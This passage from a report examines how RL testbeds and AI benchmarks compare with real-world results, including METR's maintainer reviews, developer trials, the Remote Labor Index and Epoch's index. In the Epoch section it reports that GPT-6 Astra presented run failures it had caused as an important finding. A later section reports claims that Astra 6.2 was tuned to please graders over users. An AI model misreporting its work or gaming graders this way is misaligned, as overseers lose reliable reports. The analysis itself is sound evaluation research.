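The team also tested whether PPO copes better with domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's physics during training to prepare the policy for differences in the real machine. The narrowest version varied each body's mass by up to 15 percent, and the broadest varied it from half to 1.8 times its normal value. Friction, length and motor strength were varied similarly. All three algorithms could benefit, but none consistently benefited more than the others. Broader variation did not reliably help. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, policies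 trained with the narrowest range did well even under conditions outside that range.

This finding weakens one possible explanation for PPO's popularity, but the study only moved policies between versions of the same simulator and never tested them on a real robot. For each algorithm and training range, it also reported the transfer results of the best of six training runs, which probably inflated the scores.

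### Physical Atari

A physical version of Atari lets researchers study the step from simulation to reality without an expensive laboratory. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera watches the screen. The system costs less than $1,000. It takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to what is on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. At 60 frames a second, the game advances about ten frames in that time, whereas in the usual benchmark the game pauses until the agent acts.

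In experiments published in June 2026, agents learned six games directly on the robot, using the same settings for each game. The runs took about 145 hours in total and needed no human intervention. The team then moved the trained policies to a second robot built to the same design, where they did worse in all six games. In *Pong*, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it, probably because the timing was slightly different. In two of the games, the team let agents keep learning on the second robot, and their performance improved.

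The researchers, who include Richard Sutton, favour learning directly on the machine, and these results support them where small errors in timing matter. They had not yet tested how policies trained in simulation would do on the robot. Zhou and colleagues ran that kind of test on a similar system of their own in July 2026, with a camera and a device that imitates a keyboard. They trained DQN on *Breakout* for 10 million steps in each setting and reported normalised scores, with a human tester at 1:

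| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 | 0.3 days |
| Simulation | Camera and keyboard | 0.02 | 0.3 days |
| Camera and keyboard | Camera and keyboard | 0.49 | 19.1 days |

The simulation-trained policy failed to transfer, but the algorithm still learned something when trained in the new setting. The camera alone was enough to cause the failure, since the policy scored only 0.01 when it used the camera but sent its moves directly to the game. An agent trained on the real system, with camera and keyboard, was not robust either. Its score fell from 0.49 to 0.02 when the team shifted the cropped camera picture up by five pixels.

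These figures come from one game and one algorithm, with one trained agent for each setting. Zhou and colleagues also did not try to prepare the simulated agent for a camera, for example by varying the brightness and position of the picture during training. An unprepared policy can therefore be expected to score near zero, and such a score is little evidence about the careful simulation training used for walking robots.

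### Qwen models and a few maths tests

Since early 2025, many researchers have used language models as a testbed for reinforcement learning. They often take a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and train it on maths problems, rewarding each correct final answer. They then report scores on a few tests, such as MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and the 30 problems from one year of the AIME, an American school competition. They hope that a method that improves reasoning in this setting will also do so in other models and subjects.

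*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by giving rewards at random. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 points for rewarding wrong answers and 29.1 for rewarding correct ones. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave little or no improvement in models from other families, including Llama and OLMo.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but the team argues that they can still push the model in a consistent direction because of clipping, which GRPO inherited from PPO. Clipping sets upper and lower limits around a word's previous probability and ignores any push that would move the probability further outside them. With ε = 0.2, a word that had a probability of 90 percent has limits of 72 and 108 percent. Its probability can fall below the lower limit but can never reach the upper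 one, so clipping blocks only downward pushes. The most likely words therefore get a net push upwards, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. When the team removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

This Qwen model often worked through problems by writing computer code, even though it could not run the code, and it was more accurate when it wrote code. The share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent during training, which happened to help. Models without a similarly useful habit had less to gain.

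Another possible explanation is that the test questions leaked into the model's training data. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question. The model completed 54.6 percent of the questions word for word, but none on a newer test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, correct rewards improved the model but random rewards gave no consistent gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a set of components inside the model that retrieve memorised solutions after training with false rewards.

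Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025) that leakage does not explain the whole effect, because false rewards can also help models on tests that have not leaked. The size of the original gain is also uncertain. In a 2025 post on incorrect baselines, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu pointed out that several popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had reported lower starting scores for Qwen models than other evaluations found. If a model scores low at first because it formats its answers badly, almost any training that fixes the format will seem to improve its reasoning. But a low starting score would inflate the gain from correct rewards too, so this objection also counts against the papers that *Spurious Rewards* criticised.

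Many other reported gains may be noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) re-evaluated published models under the same conditions. On small tests such as AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, changing only the random seed used to generate answers produced a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Most of the reinforcement learning methods tested on small models brought modest gains, well below the published claims, and often did worse on the following year's problems. Training on worked solutions from stronger models gave more dependable improvements.

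The criticism in these studies applies mainly to papers that claim a gain of a few points for a new variant of GRPO on one small Qwen model. The studies do not show that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a far larger model, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME 2024 during training with correct rewards. DeepSeek averaged many attempts at each problem, and seed noise cannot explain a gain of 55 points.

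### What to expect and what to check first

A good result on a testbed is a reason to try a method on a new problem. The method is more likely to outperform the alternatives there if the new problem has similar starting conditions and allows the same access to resets and parallel copies of the environment. PPO's value network was useful for agents that began with random behaviour, but much less useful for language models that were already fluent. The size of a gain on a testbed is a poor basis for a budget. A trained policy may not transfer even to a second copy of the same robot.

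Before adopting a new method for training a language model, a practitioner can run these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Measure the untrained model again with a suitable prompt and enough room for long answers. Some of the published gain may disappear.
2. Test both models on problems written after the training data was collected.
3. Repeat both evaluations with different seeds. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging ten evaluations of each model lowers this to about 2.2. More seeds do not make up for having only 30 problems, though.
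4. Train once more with random rewards. Any gain that remains did not come from the reward.
5. Repeat the training on a model from another family.

An engineer can first test a policy for a physical system in the simulator by adding the delay measured on the real machine, shifting the camera image by a few pixels and varying the physics slightly. A policy that fails under these changes is not ready for the machine. Once a policy passes, the next step is to test it on at least two machines of the same design, with the existing controller as the baseline and ready to take over.

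## Benchmark gains compared with results outside the benchmark

Researchers can test a language model outside a benchmark by giving its work to professionals in the field and seeing whether they would accept it or whether it saves them time. Many such tests have been run since 2025. Most of the results have been much lower than benchmark scores, but some are now rising very quickly.

### Maintainers' reviews of code that passes its tests

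On SWE-bench Verified, a model's code only has to pass hidden tests, while in a real open-source project it also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) go into the official version. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compares these two standards. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of its 500 tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

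The five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out between June 2024 and September 2025. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether good changes were failing the tests, and found this on only one of 27 tasks. It therefore assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found far more faulty tests, but a faulty test doesn't affect the result when the model's solution is wrong anyway.

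Maintainers also disagree with each other. When METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 percent. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

The maintainers' adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests on about 56 percent of tasks, so the adjusted approval rate was about 32 percent. Some rejected changes ignored the project's conventions or were too wordy, and some broke other code or did not fix the problem.

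METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier.

METR's own staff had done a smaller review in 2025, with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 18 harder tasks. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of the solutions the staff reviewed was ready to merge.

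Researchers have raised similar objections to work by newer models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be too critical of other people's answers to their own questions, but they know better than any automatic grader whether those answers are useful.

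### A constant discount or a widening gap

If outside results are always lower than benchmark scores by the same amount, a reader can correct for the difference. This is not possible if the difference keeps changing. There are also two kinds of constant discount, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the share of tasks on which a model passes the tests rises from 40 to 80 percent in a year, and maintainers would have approved 20 percent at the start:

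| If the discount is | Approved at the start | Approved a year later | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant number of points | 20% | 60% | 20 points |
| A constant share of the score | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| A growing share of the score | 20% | 30% | 50 points |

In the second row, the gap doubles although the benchmark has not got worse, since half of the passing solutions are acceptable both at the start and a year later. Only the third row shows a score becoming a less reliable measure of whether solutions meet the maintainers' standard.

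METR found that the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, and called this weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence for the third row. METR's counts imply that the test score rose about 28 points a year, and that the average gap between the test score and the approval rate was about 43 percent of the average test score. If that share had stayed constant, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. The observed 9.6 has a standard error of 5.5, so it is consistent with a constant share and not clearly different from zero.

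The trend also depends on which results are included. Among models that held the record when they came out, the gap widened by only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap narrowed. METR's study shows a large gap, but it can't show whether the gap was growing.

### Trials with developers and laboratory novices

Reviewers judge what a model produces by itself, but most people work with a model and correct its mistakes. In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial to measure whether working this way helps. The 16 participants were experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

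Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR says the later study of maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because code that passes its tests may still need a lot of work.

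METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits finished 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include zero, so neither group was clearly faster or slower with AI.

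METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, so the tasks AI helped with most were the most likely to be missing from the trial. METR decided to change the design because such a trial becomes harder to run as the tools improve.

Laboratory work is further from the tasks language models are trained on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on a series of biology procedures. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Models had already outscored experts on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

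In the trial, 5.2 percent of the group with models (about four people) completed all the core procedures, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group (about five people). Numbers this small provide little evidence about small or moderate benefits. The group with models did better on four of the five individual procedures. A statistical analysis that combined the procedures estimated that access to language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that models of that period did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, although the written tests might have suggested that they would.

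All three trials began in 2025 and tested the models available at the time. A trial takes months to organise, run and analyse, so developers have already replaced the models by the time the results are ready. Higher benchmark scores since then do not show how much more the newer models would have helped.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

Testing every new model on the same set of real jobs is quicker. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced such a set, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on these projects and earned more than $140,000.

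The agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. This is still a benchmark, but its standard is close to a paying client's.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
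| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 percent, a difference of one project. With 240 projects, Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so its lead is far too large to be due to chance.

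Some of the rise from 4.2 to 15.8 percent may be due to a new harness rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the new harness, used in July, gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for a project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

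The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluated before American export controls interrupted the work. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well above the other models.

The projects also leave out much of what freelancers do. Welingelichte Kringen points out that none involves talking to a client or manual work, and none lasts for months. The agents did best at audio, images, written reports and finding and organising data. They had the most trouble with projects made up of many files that must fit together, such as a model of a house that has to look right from every side. They also often failed at programming projects, although models score very highly on coding benchmarks.

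In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review this index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

### An automated judge that worked until the models improved

Evaluating these projects is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an agent that opened both deliverables in the appropriate programs and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center then adjusted the agent's threshold so that its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent.

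| Models | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores for the two newer models were two to three times too high. A correction that had worked for one generation of models failed for the next, which is better evidence of a widening gap than anything in METR's study of maintainers. However, this evidence covers only two newer models, and the way the Center set the threshold partly guaranteed the close match on the older ones.

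The judge failed because judging the work requires many of the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who opens the 3D model sees this at once, but an agent that is bad at using 3D software may not. Such a judge will probably make this mistake more often as AI models get better at producing work that looks finished.

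The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it was useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much work any of them could do.

### Results at work

An organisation can also test models on its own work, which its staff know how to judge. Epoch AI did this with 11 tasks, including graphic design, research planning and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee.

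These tasks still count as failures, because a manager would have rejected or returned all of the work. A model can meet 65 percent of the requirements and still fail almost every task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per requirement, it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern explains why steady progress on the parts of a job may have little effect on employment for years and then a large one.

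Some of the mistakes were also serious. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it. An average over the remaining tasks leaves out this success, so it makes the models look worse than they are. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard for an employee.

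In a much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge text-based tasks from their own occupations. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations of over 6,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor list. They found little evidence that AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks, and a lot of evidence that it improves gradually at many. They chose tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so their results do not cover the parts of these jobs that involve equipment, colleagues or customers.

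Better work on single tasks may have little effect on what an organisation produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to review, test and combine the extra code before a release, and users do not have more time to try new software just because developers can write it faster. The extra code was not necessarily bad, but a company should not expect its sales to grow as fast as its models' coding scores.

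### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Reviews and trials are slow and expensive, so many people look for agreement between benchmarks instead. If a model does well on dozens of different tests, its score is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of any one of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results with a formula similar to those that psychologists use for exams:

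expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. With a = 0.1, it scores about 73 percent when C is 10 points higher than D and about 88 percent when C is 20 points higher.

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, choosing those that best reproduce the published scores. The models need not all be run on the same tests. If models 1 and 2 were both run on test A, and models 2 and 3 were both run on test B, model 2 links models 1 and 3. Epoch AI can therefore compare an old model, whose tests are now too easy, with a new one that was never run on those tests. The formula depends only on differences between values, so Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

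A single number can describe so many tests only because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Statisticians call whatever lies behind such a pattern a common factor. A model's index value gives a good idea of how it will do on a similar test it hasn't taken, but the pattern doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Broad ability could produce it, and so could the practice on exam questions that raised newer models' scores on both MMLU and GSM8K.

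Averaging scores across more benchmarks reduces only the errors that the benchmarks don't share. Suppose each of 20 benchmarks has an independent error of 5 points, and all of them also overstate a model's usefulness by 5 points. Averaging shrinks the independent error to about 1.1 points (5/√20) but leaves the overstatement at 5 points. Benchmarks may well share errors, because most of them consist of clearly stated tasks that a computer can grade.

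One number also hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indices:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A company that wants help with its software would choose the wrong model if it looked only at the first row.

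The index can be roughly compared with the freelance projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index in October 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them at 166. In the November ranking of the Remote Labor Index, the first two completed 50 and 51 projects and the other two completed 41 and 43. Both measures rank the same pair higher, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The first index would have been much less useful for predicting the completion rate, which was about a fifth for each model.

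### Scores without natural units

On most benchmarks, equal gains in score don't necessarily mean equal gains in skill, because the skill a point represents depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers included. Suppose a model's skill rises by one level every year, and it can do every task up to its own level. Test A has 20 tasks at each of five levels, so the model completes 20 more tasks each year. Test B has 80 tasks at the third level and five at each of the others, so the model completes 80 more tasks in the year it reaches the third level and five more in each of the other years.

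| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on test A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Score on test B | 5 | 10 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

Test A shows steady progress, while Test B shows a breakthrough in the third year followed by stagnation, although the model and its progress are the same. Both tests would rank models correctly, and both could show when a model first does a certain task. Neither curve is good evidence that progress is speeding up, or that a model scoring 50 percent is halfway to mastering the subject.

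Even when the tasks stay the same, the conclusion can depend on how someone expresses the score. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in about eight months, then to 41.3 percent in about four more:

| Measure of progress | First eight months | Next four months |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per month | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| Months needed to double the rate | 3.0 | 2.9 |
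| Monthly growth in the odds of success | 28% | 39% |

Progress became almost four times as fast by the first measure, while its pace hardly changed by the second. The third measure, which is closest to how the Capabilities Index treats scores, shows a speedup between those two. The Center for AI Safety uses the second measure when it describes the rate as doubling every three months. The rate cannot keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it above 100 percent.

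### METR's time horizon

METR avoids arbitrary points by measuring the difficulty of a task in human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for that task, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With b = 1 and a horizon of one hour, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

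A time horizon can be easier to relate to work outside the test than a percentage score, because a manager can estimate how much of a team's work consists of tasks that take less than an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

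A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model often finishes much sooner. The model fails half of these five-hour tasks, so a manager cannot rely on it for them. In the example above, the horizon for 80 percent success is only 15 minutes.

METR's human completion times depend on who does the work. Its testers were skilled but, like new contractors, did not know the projects in advance. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A model with a five-hour horizon may therefore only be able to do work that would take an experienced employee much less than five hours. METR's tasks also tend to be tidier than ordinary work, with clear goals and automatic grading.

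Models become harder to measure as they improve, because the tests require longer tasks, which are expensive to create and try out on people. In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the freelance projects and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Some programming and digital art that would take a person hours takes models only minutes, but models fail at other work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording or playtesting a video game. Human time is therefore a reasonable unit for software tasks, but not for remote work in general.

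### Inflated scores and underestimated progress

Critics of benchmarks can cite most of the results above, and Reed (2026) builds a general argument on them in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks models become good at what they practise, but that the internet contains the work itself in only a few fields, such as programming. For most jobs it contains advice and commentary, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary instead of from games. He also argues that developers cannot simulate the missing practice, because only real customers, voters or opponents can show whether an idea works. He concludes that an AI improving itself inside a data centre, guided only by benchmarks, would mostly become better at benchmarks.

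In METR's study, the share of code changes that maintainers would approve rose over the whole period, roughly in proportion to SWE-bench scores. Reed cites the study as a sign that developers can raise these scores without raising the approval rate. This fits one step in the study, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, when the share of changes that passed the tests rose but the share that maintainers would approve hardly did.

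The rapid progress on freelance projects is also hard to explain if models only learned to pass tests, since human evaluators judged the work and many projects involve sound, images or design. This progress does not refute Reed's argument about an isolated data centre, though, because companies have been selling these models to millions of users and so get the kind of feedback he considers necessary.

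A newer example for the critics is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reports that it solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. He thinks it is optimised for what an automated grader would reward, and says most of the feedback has been negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. Online reactions are not a random sample of users, but one would expect a high score and a poor reception if training had favoured the grader over the customer.

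Hands-on reports can also support the opposite view. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model used the code of two existing programs to work out how to control the keyboard and wrote six games for it, all from one request. Mollick considers the model almost as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps that have become harder to describe. However, he chose the challenges himself, and one of them, setting up a business that earns $20,000 in a year, takes a year to judge.

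People who discount benchmark results also have to explain why so many experts underestimated AI progress. Chinchilla, for instance, passed a score on MMLU more than a year before forecasters expected a model to reach it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at 8.6 percent on average, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put it at 2.3 percent. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

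These forecasts underestimated AI's test results, but experts have also overestimated how useful AI is in practice. Before METR's first trial with developers, economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39 percent and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Raising those predictions to correct for the earlier underestimates would have made them less accurate.
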